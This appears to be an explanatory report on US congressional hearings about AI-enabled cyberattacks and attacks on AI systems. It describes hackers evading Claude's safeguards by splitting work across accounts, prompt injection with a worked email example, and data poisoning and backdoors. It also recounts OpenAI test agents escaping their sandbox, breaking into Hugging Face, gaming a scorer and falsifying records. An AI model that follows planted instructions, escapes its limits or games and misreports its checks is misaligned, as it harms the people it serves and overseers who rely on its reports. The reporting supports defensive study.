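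### The espionage campaign through Claude

In mid-September 2025, two months after the roundtable, Anthropic detected a campaign by hackers who had built their own system around Claude. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. The fullest account that Congress received is the written statement of Logan Graham, Troy's superior, which the House Homeland Security Committee issued in the same file as Hansen's.

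The hackers used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs. According to Graham, a human operator entered a target, such as a company's network. Claude surveyed several targets in parallel and returned the results for the operator to review. It then looked for weak spots using third-party software, much of it free tools that defenders also use. Where it found a way in, it searched the databases, sorted the material by its value to intelligence officers and wrote a report. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, and a handful of the break-in attempts succeeded.

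Besides posing as security testers, the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work across many accounts. Each account handled a small piece that looked harmless, so the attack was visible only when the pieces were viewed together.

Graham said Claude did about 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's tasks, while people did the rest, reviewing its output and directing it. He preliminarily estimated that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager.

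A single percentage does not show who made the important decisions. In the campaign, the operators kept control of when to escalate. Claude asked for approval before it moved from surveying a network to attacking it and before it used stolen login details, and people made the final decisions about which data to take. The roles were nearly reversed in the Equifax simulation, where the model made the decisions during the attack and the researchers' programs did the technical work. Graham also did not explain what counted as one task, and a campaign that surveys 30 networks will include many small, routine ones.

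Claude also made up login details and reported successes that had not happened. The operators had to check every result it claimed, which Graham said made the operation less effective. He did not estimate how many hours this took, so it is hard to say how much labour the hackers saved. The campaign used no new methods of attack, and Graham thought it was important because of its speed and scale.

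Outsiders have had little evidence to check these claims. Graham named no victims, and Anthropic shared the technical traces of the attack with the authorities and partners, including other AI developers. When the company published its account in November 2025, some security researchers doubted that hackers could get such dependable work from a model that often frustrated its ordinary users. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor and former security chief who testified alongside Graham, called the use of AI to coordinate a whole attack a critical development. But he relied on Anthropic's report, so his agreement does not independently confirm it.

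Anthropic said it had high confidence in attributing the attacks to China. It based this on the network the hackers used to reach Claude, their choice of targets and their working hours. The hackers kept to the Chinese working day, with a break for lunch, and took Chinese national holidays off. Someone else could imitate that schedule, but imitating the network and targets as well would be harder.

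Anthropic had something to gain from the story, because the campaign supported its arguments for government testing and for limits on selling advanced chips to China, both of which Graham made in his statement. But the company was also admitting that strangers had deceived its flagship product and used it for espionage, and it would probably have left out the invented login details if it had wanted only to impress. The outline of the campaign is therefore fairly credible. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is much less certain, and it should not be used to measure how autonomous hacking had become by late 2025.

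### The hearing of 17 December 2025

Graham testified in place of Dario Amodei, whom the committee had invited. The companies had "moved to have lower-level executives testify instead", and their leaders were to attend mostly closed roundtables later, according to Briefly's *Scoop*, a digest of an Axios report. A committee spokeswoman said closed sessions would allow "more substantive discussions". Anthropic and the committee later met privately and talked mostly about model distillation and export controls.

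Graham was in some ways the better witness, since his team studies what Claude can do in a cyberattack, but he could say less about Anthropic's dealings with the government. When Dale Strong of Alabama asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see of such misuse, Graham said he was not familiar with the matter. He also could not tell Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma, one of the two chairmen, which part of the department had worked with the company.

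The other witnesses were Hansen, Coates and Eddy Zervigon, who runs the encryption company Quantum XChange. Ogles swore in all four, according to the transcript in Rev's *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen members attended, according to the official printed record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Eight of them asked questions. The campaign took up only part of the hearing, which also covered quantum computing and cloud services. Members also raised skilled immigration and the electricity demand of data centres.

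Several members described the campaign in stronger terms than the evidence allowed. Brecheen said in his opening statement that such attacks could now run "with little to no human interaction", but Graham's written statement lists the points at which people had to approve the next stage. Graham had somewhat encouraged the impression of little human involvement by calling the campaign "largely autonomous" in his spoken remarks. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, called it the first known AI-powered attack "against our country". Graham's written statement describes the targets as foreign governments and global companies and does not give the number of American ones. No member asked how Anthropic had arrived at 80 to 90 per cent or who the victims were.

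Magaziner asked why Anthropic took about two weeks to notice the attack. Graham answered that the hackers had hidden where their traffic came from, divided the work into innocent-looking parts and lied to the model. Magaziner replied that any request to look for weaknesses in a network ought to raise an immediate flag. But security staff make the same request every day, so a model that refused it would be of little use to them. The hackers had exploited this overlap between legitimate and malicious requests. Answering Morgan Luttrell of Texas, Graham said that automated monitoring had picked up the activity and that people had then investigated it. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

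Coates warned that attacks now move so fast that defenders often miss the first signs and react only when an attack is "already in progress". An intruder who works slowly leaves signs, such as an unusual login, that an alert defender can act on before any data is stolen. If software carries out the same attack in minutes, the signs may still be there, but nobody has time to read them. Coates expected smaller organisations such as hospitals and schools to suffer most, because they rely on slow, manual checks.

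Coates supported this with figures from Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches. Organisations took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and fully repaired only about 54 per cent of those flaws. Attackers can exploit flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities on a large scale within a median of five days. These figures show that defenders were already too slow before AI-run attacks became a concern, but they do not measure how often early signs now come too late, and Coates gave no other data on that.

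Anthropic was able to detect the Claude campaign because the hackers had to use its servers, which Graham called "an enormous strategic advantage". If hackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer could see their activity, and the victim would have to notice the attack without that help. Coates's warning applies most strongly to such attacks.

Hansen was more hopeful. He pointed out that the hackers had largely used commodity tools, and that defenders can use AI to find and repair the same weaknesses first. He told the committee about two Google systems, one that finds unknown flaws in widely used software and one that repairs flaws in code. His written statement also covered prompt injection.

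Two Democrats, Magaziner and Shri Thanedar of Michigan, cited the campaign in criticising President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Graham did not comment on the decision, but said that Chinese laboratories with similar computing power could train models that hack as well as American ones, and that attacks from those models would be harder to detect. He was describing future models, since the hackers in this case had used an American one.

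Ogles thanked Anthropic for its report and ended by proposing a working group of outside experts that would report to Congress. Axios also highlighted the witnesses' call for better channels between companies and agencies. Graham wanted those channels to be "good and quick and sensitive".

### The April briefings and the Mythos demonstration

By spring 2026, developers were briefing Congress on new models before most of the public could use them. On 23 April, the day after NCITE's event, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in two separate classified sessions, Axios reported. Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from general release, while OpenAI had chosen to release GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers that gave different users different levels of access.

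A committee aide told Axios that the sessions dealt with the new models and what they meant for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. They also touched on a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". The aide mentioned no demonstration. Because the sessions were classified, outsiders can't know what evidence the companies presented or how closely the staff questioned it. Both companies were also working to give federal agencies access to the models.

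Members saw Mythos at work three weeks later, in a closed briefing on 13 May 2026. CyberScoop reported the briefing that day, and the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) also places it in May and describes it as "one of the first live demonstrations of Mythos given to Congress". Graham led the session for Anthropic with Josh Tilstra, who works on its national security programmes.

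What the model did there is much less clear. The aide who spoke to CyberScoop said that members saw how advanced AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". The committee's description, published in July, also covers only finding flaws, and it follows the aide's wording so closely that it hardly counts as a second account.

Garbarino has told a more alarming story, in which someone instructed the model to find a flaw in a bank and empty the accounts. The bank was almost certainly simulated, although this has not been publicly confirmed. An attack on real accounts would have been a serious crime, and Anthropic had used a replica for its earlier demonstration. The story may not be about the 13 May briefing, since Garbarino has held other private meetings with AI companies.

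The two versions differ greatly. Security researchers find software flaws every day, though a model may do it much faster. To empty accounts, a model would also have to use the flaw to break in, reach the payment system and get past the bank's fraud controls. If the bank was a simulation, the result would depend on which of these obstacles its builders had included and how much help the model received. Singer and colleagues published such details for the Equifax replica, so outsiders can see how impressive that result was and where it fell short, but the only source for the bank result is Garbarino's recollection.

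The discussion afterwards seems to have been mostly about access. A second person who attended told CyberScoop that members of both parties wanted to preserve the American lead in computing power. They asked whether federal agencies, including CISA, were using Mythos. At the time, the National Security Agency reportedly had access and CISA did not. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted some military uses of Claude, but was still using Mythos to look for flaws.

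The committee aide concluded that agencies urgently needed the most advanced models to repair flaws before foreign governments or criminals exploited them. That may well be right, but it also suited the company giving the demonstration. Members could not learn from one live demonstration how often Mythos misses a flaw or reports one that isn't there, and an agency would need to know both before relying on it.

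Committee Democrats asked for a classified briefing of their own. The public hearing on 4 June had a broader subject. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), the statement of Google's head of threat intelligence, gives the hearing's title, which refers to frontier models, agents and AI coding tools but does not mention Mythos.

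## Attacks on AI systems themselves

The hackers who used Claude for espionage were customers who lied about their purpose. Outsiders can also make an AI system harm the people who rely on it, by feeding it misleading text or tampering with its training data. Developers face attacks from competitors, who can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Congress has heard a good deal about this copying but much less about misleading text and data tampering.

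### Prompt injection and hijacked agents

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types a message that makes the AI system disregard the instructions of the business running it. For example, a shop's chatbot might offer a discount the shop never approved. The attacker controls only their own side of the conversation.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI system will read, without having to interact with the system directly. NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI, calls this "agent hijacking" when the instructions cause an agent to take harmful actions. The hijacked agent already has its owner's permissions, so the attacker does not need to steal a password.

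Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise their morning email and list the options for Friday's team lunch. A caterer has emailed a menu, followed by a sentence telling any AI assistant to list the fish pie first and call it the team's favourite. The assistant receives the worker's request and the caterer's email as one run of text. Nothing in that text reliably distinguishes commands from information, so the assistant may follow the caterer's instruction as well as the worker's. If it does, the worker reads that fish pie is the team's favourite, with no sign that the claim came from the caterer.

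The caterer controlled only the wording of one email. The result is trivial because this assistant can only write summaries. If it could also open confidential files and write to outsiders, the same method could leak a document.

Instructions planted in incoming mail are hard to filter out before the assistant reads them, because ordinary office email is also full of instructions. The worker may well want the assistant to act on "Please move Friday's lunch to one o'clock," which has the same form as the caterer's sentence. The difference lies in who is entitled to ask and what the worker would want, and a filter can't determine either from the wording alone. It will therefore block some useful mail unless it is lenient enough to let some injections through. The sender can also reword a blocked message and try again.

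Other defences limit what the assistant can do after it reads something malicious. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, suggests that in riskier uses no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. Security specialists call this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that followed this rule could read both the caterer's email and the worker's files, but could not send anything out. Meserole concedes that an agent with fewer powers is less useful. The rule also would not have stopped the fish pie recommendation, because writing summaries is the assistant's job. If the summary had compared bids for a contract, the worker might have chosen the wrong supplier even though the assistant stayed within its permissions.

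### Google's layered defence

In written testimony in December 2025, Hansen described how Google protects its Gemini models against indirect injection. A Google team constantly attacks Gemini with software that generates injections aimed at sensitive information, a practice Google calls automated red teaming. Google then trains Gemini on a large collection of these attacks to teach it to ignore malicious instructions while still doing what the user asked. Google also checks the model's inputs and outputs and places limits on the system around it, so that one layer can catch some of what another misses.

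Hansen called this an ongoing process and did not claim it had solved the problem. He did not say how many attacks still succeed against Gemini after the training, so the committee could not judge from his statement how well the layers work.

He also compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a badly built site runs them. He suggested that organisations could adapt the defences they already use, such as cleaning up and limiting user input. The comparison explains the attack well but makes the defence look easier than it is. Programmers can tell a database which part of a message is a command and which part is data, but current language models offer no equally firm separation.

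Developers cannot repair an AI agent the way they repair ordinary software, according to *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* by Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An agent's weights contain no faulty line of code to correct. The same input can lead to different actions, and even after retraining it is hard to confirm that a fix holds in untested situations. They recommend that a person approve irreversible actions, such as money transfers, and that the owner keep an unalterable record of what the agent did.

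Automated red teaming prepares a model only for the attacks that the developer's software generates. NIST concluded from early experiments that tests must keep adapting, because new red teaming can expose weaknesses in systems that already resist known attacks. Public contests are one way to find new attacks, and they also provide the best available figures on how often injections work.

### How often the attacks succeed

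*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules. The successes included unauthorised access to data and illegal financial transactions, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. A second contest tested only indirect injection and was harder because attackers also had to hide the hijacking from the user. According to Dziemian's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), the security company Gray Swan designed this contest with both CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

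| | Contest of March–April 2025 | Contest published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | More than 272,000 |
| Task | Make an agent break its rules | Hijack an agent without the user noticing |
| Result | More than 62,000 successes | No model resisted every attack |
| Source | Zou and colleagues; The Decoder | Dziemian |

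About 3.4 per cent of attempts in the 2025 contest succeeded. Even a rate this low gives little reassurance, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent 3.4 per cent chance, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about half the time. This calculation is only illustrative, because the real odds depend on the model and the attacker's skill, and many of the 62,000 successes may be variations on a few tricks.

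Participants in the second contest averaged nearly 600 attempts each. A criminal who sent 600 strange emails to one office would probably attract attention, but could instead send one to each of 600 offices. Developers have since replaced the models tested in the contests, so the results do not give a success rate for the newest agents.

Outsiders can check only some of this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the second contest, reports that the organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models, gave the two government institutes the complete data, and released part of it to the public. Withholding the rest was a sensible precaution, since a full release would have given working attacks to anyone who wanted them.

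### CAISI's request for information

CAISI had begun collecting outside advice before those results appeared. On 8 January 2026 it published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked how industry measures and improves the security of agents. MeriTalk quotes the request's warning that agents may be vulnerable to "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits". The request imposes no duties, but the answers can shape later guidance.

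*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

The response from Hayum and colleagues also covers agents that communicate with one another. It cites an experiment in which researchers placed a jailbreak in the memory of one simulated agent and let the agents talk in random pairs. The jailbreak spread to all one million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. It would have needed at least 20 rounds even if every conversation had passed it on, so very little slowed it down. Hayum and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are less uniform. The result shows what could happen rather than what has happened. They also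 point out that an agent currently cannot find out who built another agent or which model it runs, and they want CAISI to help develop a standard for checking identities.

### Poisoned training data

A prompt injection works only while the malicious text is in the model's input or in a memory that the model consults. Data poisoning lasts longer because the attacker tampers with material that a developer will use for training, such as public web pages or code. The model may then learn something false, or learn to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, which specialists call a backdoor. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally the rest of the time, and filtering incoming messages does not remove a fault already in the model's weights.

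The usual proposal is to track where training data comes from and check the data before use. Hansen included this in Google's security framework, and Joyce asked in June 2026 for transparency about a model's lineage and training data. Such records would help a developer find every model trained on a bad source. They offer less protection if the developer is the attacker, since it could falsify them.

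The written statements from the two hearings contain no confirmed case of deliberate poisoning. Vince Fong, a California Republican, raised the danger in June and asked Joyce how to protect the integrity of AI systems. Her reply mainly covered foreign hackers already inside American infrastructure and Google's published threat reports. Poisoning is plausible on the evidence Congress has received, but that evidence doesn't establish how large the danger is.

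### Adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation, one of the concerns behind the House inquiry into Chinese models, leaves the attacked model working normally. The attacker is a customer who controls only the questions sent to the model. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but developers object to industrial-scale distillation that violates their terms of service.

Meserole explained to Congress that copying an American model transfers its abilities but not its safeguards, whereas Ogles had told the same hearing that a foreign adversary copies the model and "strips out those safeguards". Copying could give a foreign government a capable hacking model sooner. If the copier then published the weights, criminals could use the model too.

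Meserole said that foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trail by about four to six. He did not think it was a coincidence that a large network of services for distilling American models had appeared over the same period (Hendrix's transcript). He may be right, but foreign laboratories also do their own research, and he did not estimate how much of the change was due to copying. His written statement relies on reports by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies belong to his organisation and say they are victims of distillation.

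Distillation is difficult to detect because a single question from someone copying a model can look like any other customer's. Meserole said the information needed to recognise the pattern is spread across many companies, and competition law makes them wary of sharing it. The Forum had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Clearer legal guidance would help, but it would need limits, because if the largest developers could jointly decide which customers to cut off, they could also shut out legitimate competitors.

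Google tried another approach in January 2026, when it disrupted IPIDEA, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Joyce told the hearing that this had affected more than 500 malicious groups, which used the network to distill models and conceal their location. She did not say how many were distilling models.

### The hearing of 4 June 2026

Ogles swore in the four witnesses, and four members asked questions: Ogles, Fong, Magaziner and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models two days earlier, so much of the discussion was about early government access to those models.

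Joyce had the most direct evidence of attacks. Google had found criminals who used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a way to attack a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google and the maker fixed the flaw first. Joyce's written statement said this was the only confirmed case Google had seen. She inferred that governments were doing similar work and expected other exploits like it to be in use already.

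She also reported that a group with suspected links to China had used agents to probe Asian technology companies, and that a North Korean group had sent thousands of prompts to analyse exploits. The criminals behind the zero-day had no access to the newest models, but an older one was enough with the "harness" they had built, the software around a model that lets it carry out a task. This agrees with the Equifax experiment, in which added software mattered more than the choice of model.

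Joyce's evidence of attacks on AI systems concerned the software around them. A criminal group called TeamPCP had claimed responsibility for compromising popular code projects. These compromises could expose the digital keys that companies use to reach AI services, and thieves could use those keys to get into other systems. Joyce proposed that the online marketplaces offering add-on "skills" for agents scan each one for malicious code and unsafe instructions. The scan would be useful as one layer of defense among several.

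Joyce wrote that frontier models themselves remain "highly resilient to direct compromise", and nobody at the hearing asked whether she was including prompt injection. If she was, her claim conflicts with the contest results, since participants found a way past every model they tested. If she meant only that attackers rarely steal or alter the weights, her claim is compatible with those results.

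Meserole testified that AI's recent hacking abilities follow a trend visible for nearly two years and should not have come as a surprise. His evidence on real software flaws includes one AI system that found a single flaw in 2024 and others that found 15 and about 20 in 2025. This evidence is suggestive, but the projects differed in size. Magaziner described a sharper break, saying that some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities they had not known about.

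Jack Cable, who heads Corridor, was more worried about mistakes in code written by AI. In Corridor's own data, 13 per cent of the code changes made by agents contained a vulnerability. He said that agents write safer code per line than people do, but produce so much of it that the number of flaws still grows. He also said that giving agents security instructions at the planning stage had cut vulnerabilities by 60 per cent among Corridor's customers. Corridor sells this kind of guidance, and Cable did not describe how it had measured either figure. He told members that the best models introduce vulnerabilities about a third of the time. His written statement says, more carefully, that about a third of their code has "security or correctness issues", which include programs that do not work.

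According to Cable, developers had fixed only 6 per cent of the more than 1,500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed through Mythos. That is about 90 fixes, which can't cover everything the model found, because his written statement also says that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that it attributed to Mythos. He adds that the maintainers of Curl, another widely used program, reported only one new vulnerability, so results vary greatly between programs.

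Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that the National Security Agency had found software flaws and kept them secret for spying, and that hostile states and criminals later exploited them. He argued that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, which strengthens the case for fixing flaws promptly rather than keeping them secret. He also warned that AI could search communications the government already holds, including Americans' messages, far more thoroughly than people can.

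Attacks on AI systems themselves took up little of the discussion. Joyce mentioned prompt injection once, in passing, and no member followed up. Nobody demonstrated an attack at the hearing, and no published account of the other sessions describes anyone hijacking a working AI system in front of members. The closest was the prompt injection scenario in the July war game. A company may have demonstrated a real attack in a closed briefing without anyone reporting it.

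As far as the public record shows, members have tried models without safeguards themselves but have had to rely on descriptions of this threat. A harmless demonstration would be easy to arrange with an email like the caterer's and would show them why the wording of a message does not reveal whether an assistant should obey it. They would still need figures like those from the contests to learn how often such attacks succeed.

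Ogles pressed the witnesses on coding tools built on Chinese open-weight models, a concern behind the committee's letter to the maker of Cursor. These tools write code for other companies' products, so a weakness in that code can reach those companies' customers. He asked whether companies should check a model's origin as they check other software, and what they should ask before allowing a Chinese model in their developers' tools.

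None of the four gave him a list of questions. Joyce talked about harnesses and Meserole about distillation. Cable said companies chose Chinese models because they performed best among the models companies can adapt themselves, and that the United States should produce competitive open-weight models of its own. Guariglia replied that American models also threaten privacy as long as the law does not protect it. Michael Coates, who testified beside Hansen in December, had given a more practical answer. He proposed in writing that software contracts disclose which AI models a product uses and where they come from.

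No witness cited a case of a Chinese model sabotaging code. If Cable's 13 per cent is roughly right, sabotage would also be hard to recognise, because a planted flaw would look much like the mistakes coding agents make anyway. Companies therefore need to check the code whichever country the model comes from. Disclosure would mainly help them decide which code to check first.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether to try to stop powerful abilities from spreading. Meserole had promised not to advocate particular policies, but he wrote that efforts to protect infrastructure would fail without action against distillation as well. Cable called attempts to restrict what models can do "generally futile" and wanted Congress to spend billions of dollars to make widely used free software safer. Guariglia opposed limits on which models companies may release. Joyce said AI needed regulation but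 did not say what kind.

Even if distillation explained all of the narrowing in the gap between American and foreign models, Meserole's figures suggest that ending it would restore a lead of 12 to 18 months, a gain of six to 14 months. Defenders could use that time, but they would still have to make the repairs that Cable described. Ogles asked the witnesses to send him proposals for changing competition law, and the subcommittee kept the record open for ten days.

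## AI agents that break into systems without being told to

In every attack described so far, a person wanted the result. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the hosting platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. The break-in was the central example at a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" two months later.

### Who intended the intrusion

An unauthorised agent action is a step that an AI agent takes outside its operator's limits and that no person intended. The hackers who used Claude for espionage chose their own targets, so that was misuse by people, even though Claude did most of the work. In a hijacking, the person who planted the instructions intended the harm. If investigators find no such person inside or outside the company, the intrusion was an unauthorised agent action.

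Security evaluations complicate the test because the operator does tell the agents to hack something. OpenAI's agents had instructions to break into particular programs set up for the purpose. Those instructions did not cover Hugging Face, which was not one of the targets.

Agents write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators can read it afterwards. When investigators report that an agent believed or wanted something, they are describing that text, so the test does not depend on whether software can have intentions of its own.

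### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to obtain a "flag", data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with weaker safeguards than its public products because the goal was to learn what the models could do. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. They evaded these controls by exploiting weaknesses in an internal service that they all used to install software.

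| Date in 2026 | Event, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity knocks out the shared service; OpenAI's security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which erases the agents' messages; agents set up a new message board |
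| 9 July | An agent breaks into an application on Modal, another company's cloud platform |
| 10 July | An agent finds login details of Hugging Face users on the public internet and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
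| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, then to their role at Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Roughly 1,200 agents used the new board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that studies what frontier models can do, often with the developers' cooperation.

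The total number of agents is less certain. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000. METR's own report gives the number as "tens of thousands". Even if the total was 10,000, only about one agent in eight used the board. Many of the others may never have found it, so this does not show that they would have refused to use it.

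The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI sent its alert eight days after the main attack began and three days after Hugging Face told the public about the attack.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Agents usually turned to cheating when they were stuck. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness involved did not allow a break-in, which ExploitGym's developers had not noticed.

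Within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary with the same title as the full report). They could have submitted the flags, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag and fail them for cheating. They spent the next several days looking for ways to fool the scorer or falsify the record of their work. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

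OpenAI says a primary driver of the attack on Hugging Face was looking up solutions online. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, although Greenblatt adds that some wanted solutions or shared credentials. Both accounts may be right about different stages, because OpenAI describes an agent searching for solutions on 9 July, before hundreds of others joined in. For prevention, hiding the answers better would deal with the search for solutions, but an agent unsure how it would be scored would still have a reason to find out how the scorer works.

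Neither account suggests that the agents set out to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). This is limited comfort for the victim, because a stolen password is exposed regardless of why it was taken.

The agents also did things that made no sense for their individual tasks. One agent with a larger budget than most became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Agents recruited "sacrificial" volunteers, which ended their own runs early so that the rest could learn how the scorer reacted. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because the agents had learned to work in teams during training and carried the habit over into settings where they were supposed to work alone.

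### What outside reviewers could examine

Much of the public evidence about the agents' reasoning comes from three reviewers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI invited them back partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, as well as the messages and files from the main board.

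OpenAI agreed to a review of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 to 13 July. The review excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation. OpenAI had blocked access to the internal model behind most of the activity, so the reviewers could not run tests on it.

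OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

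The three people also didn't have time to read all of the transcripts, which were very long and numbered more than a thousand, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as "often-unreliable". The breakdown of messages by topic is therefore approximate. The main events are much more certain because OpenAI's and METR's accounts agree on them, though the two are not fully independent, since OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings.

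### Whose models were involved

OpenAI attributes the main break-in at Hugging Face to an internal research model and says that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, also took part. METR names the same two models, and Greenblatt puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5 per cent of the activity. In the press account *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) writes that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face, but the investigations do not support the claim about Anthropic. Johnson probably confuses the attack with break-ins at three other organisations, which Anthropic disclosed in the same month.

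By 10 September, Meta had also reported a breach by its agents, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Johnson includes Google among the companies whose models had carried out hacks, but gives no date or victim, so this claim needs confirmation.

There are probably more cases than those known. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all major AI companies, though most may not have involved a break-in at another organisation. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had also used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that many incidents may never become public. A company that finds one in its own test has a reason to keep quiet, and an outsider may see only unusual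 network traffic.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

The hearing took place before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that usually handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI three weeks earlier. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that his call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. The witnesses had studied the company or used to work there, and none of them could answer for its decisions.

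In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), law professor Paul Ohm spoke about liability and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos spoke about industrial systems. Three other witnesses discussed the agents' behaviour.

#### Painter on the attack

Painter mostly described what had already happened. He opened his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), by saying that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed. He told senators that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious effort to cheat on the tests, and that the agents had spent days trying to hide this.

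METR's review found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They falsified parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, but the examples the reviewers saw were small tests and easy to notice. In one of the most serious attempts at deception, an agent submitted a harmful code change with a misleading description.

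Painter also said that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days, and that they are too fast and too numerous for people to supervise in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. METR's difficulties with the transcripts support Painter's point. But the incident does not show that automated monitoring fails. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, which would mean that OpenAI had the monitoring but had not applied it to these tests. No outside reviewer has confirmed this claim.

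#### Hobbhahn on deception and unreadable reasoning

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies "scheming". His *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) defines scheming as models knowingly deceiving humans to pursue their own goals while hiding their true abilities and intentions. He told the subcommittee that researchers already see such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for this claim because the agents rarely tried to deceive people. It is better evidence that agents will falsify records when they expect a check. A method developed to fool an automated scorer might also work on a human reader.

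Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." He was referring to an OpenAI model that researchers studied in 2025, whose reasoning was not entirely in English or fully understandable.

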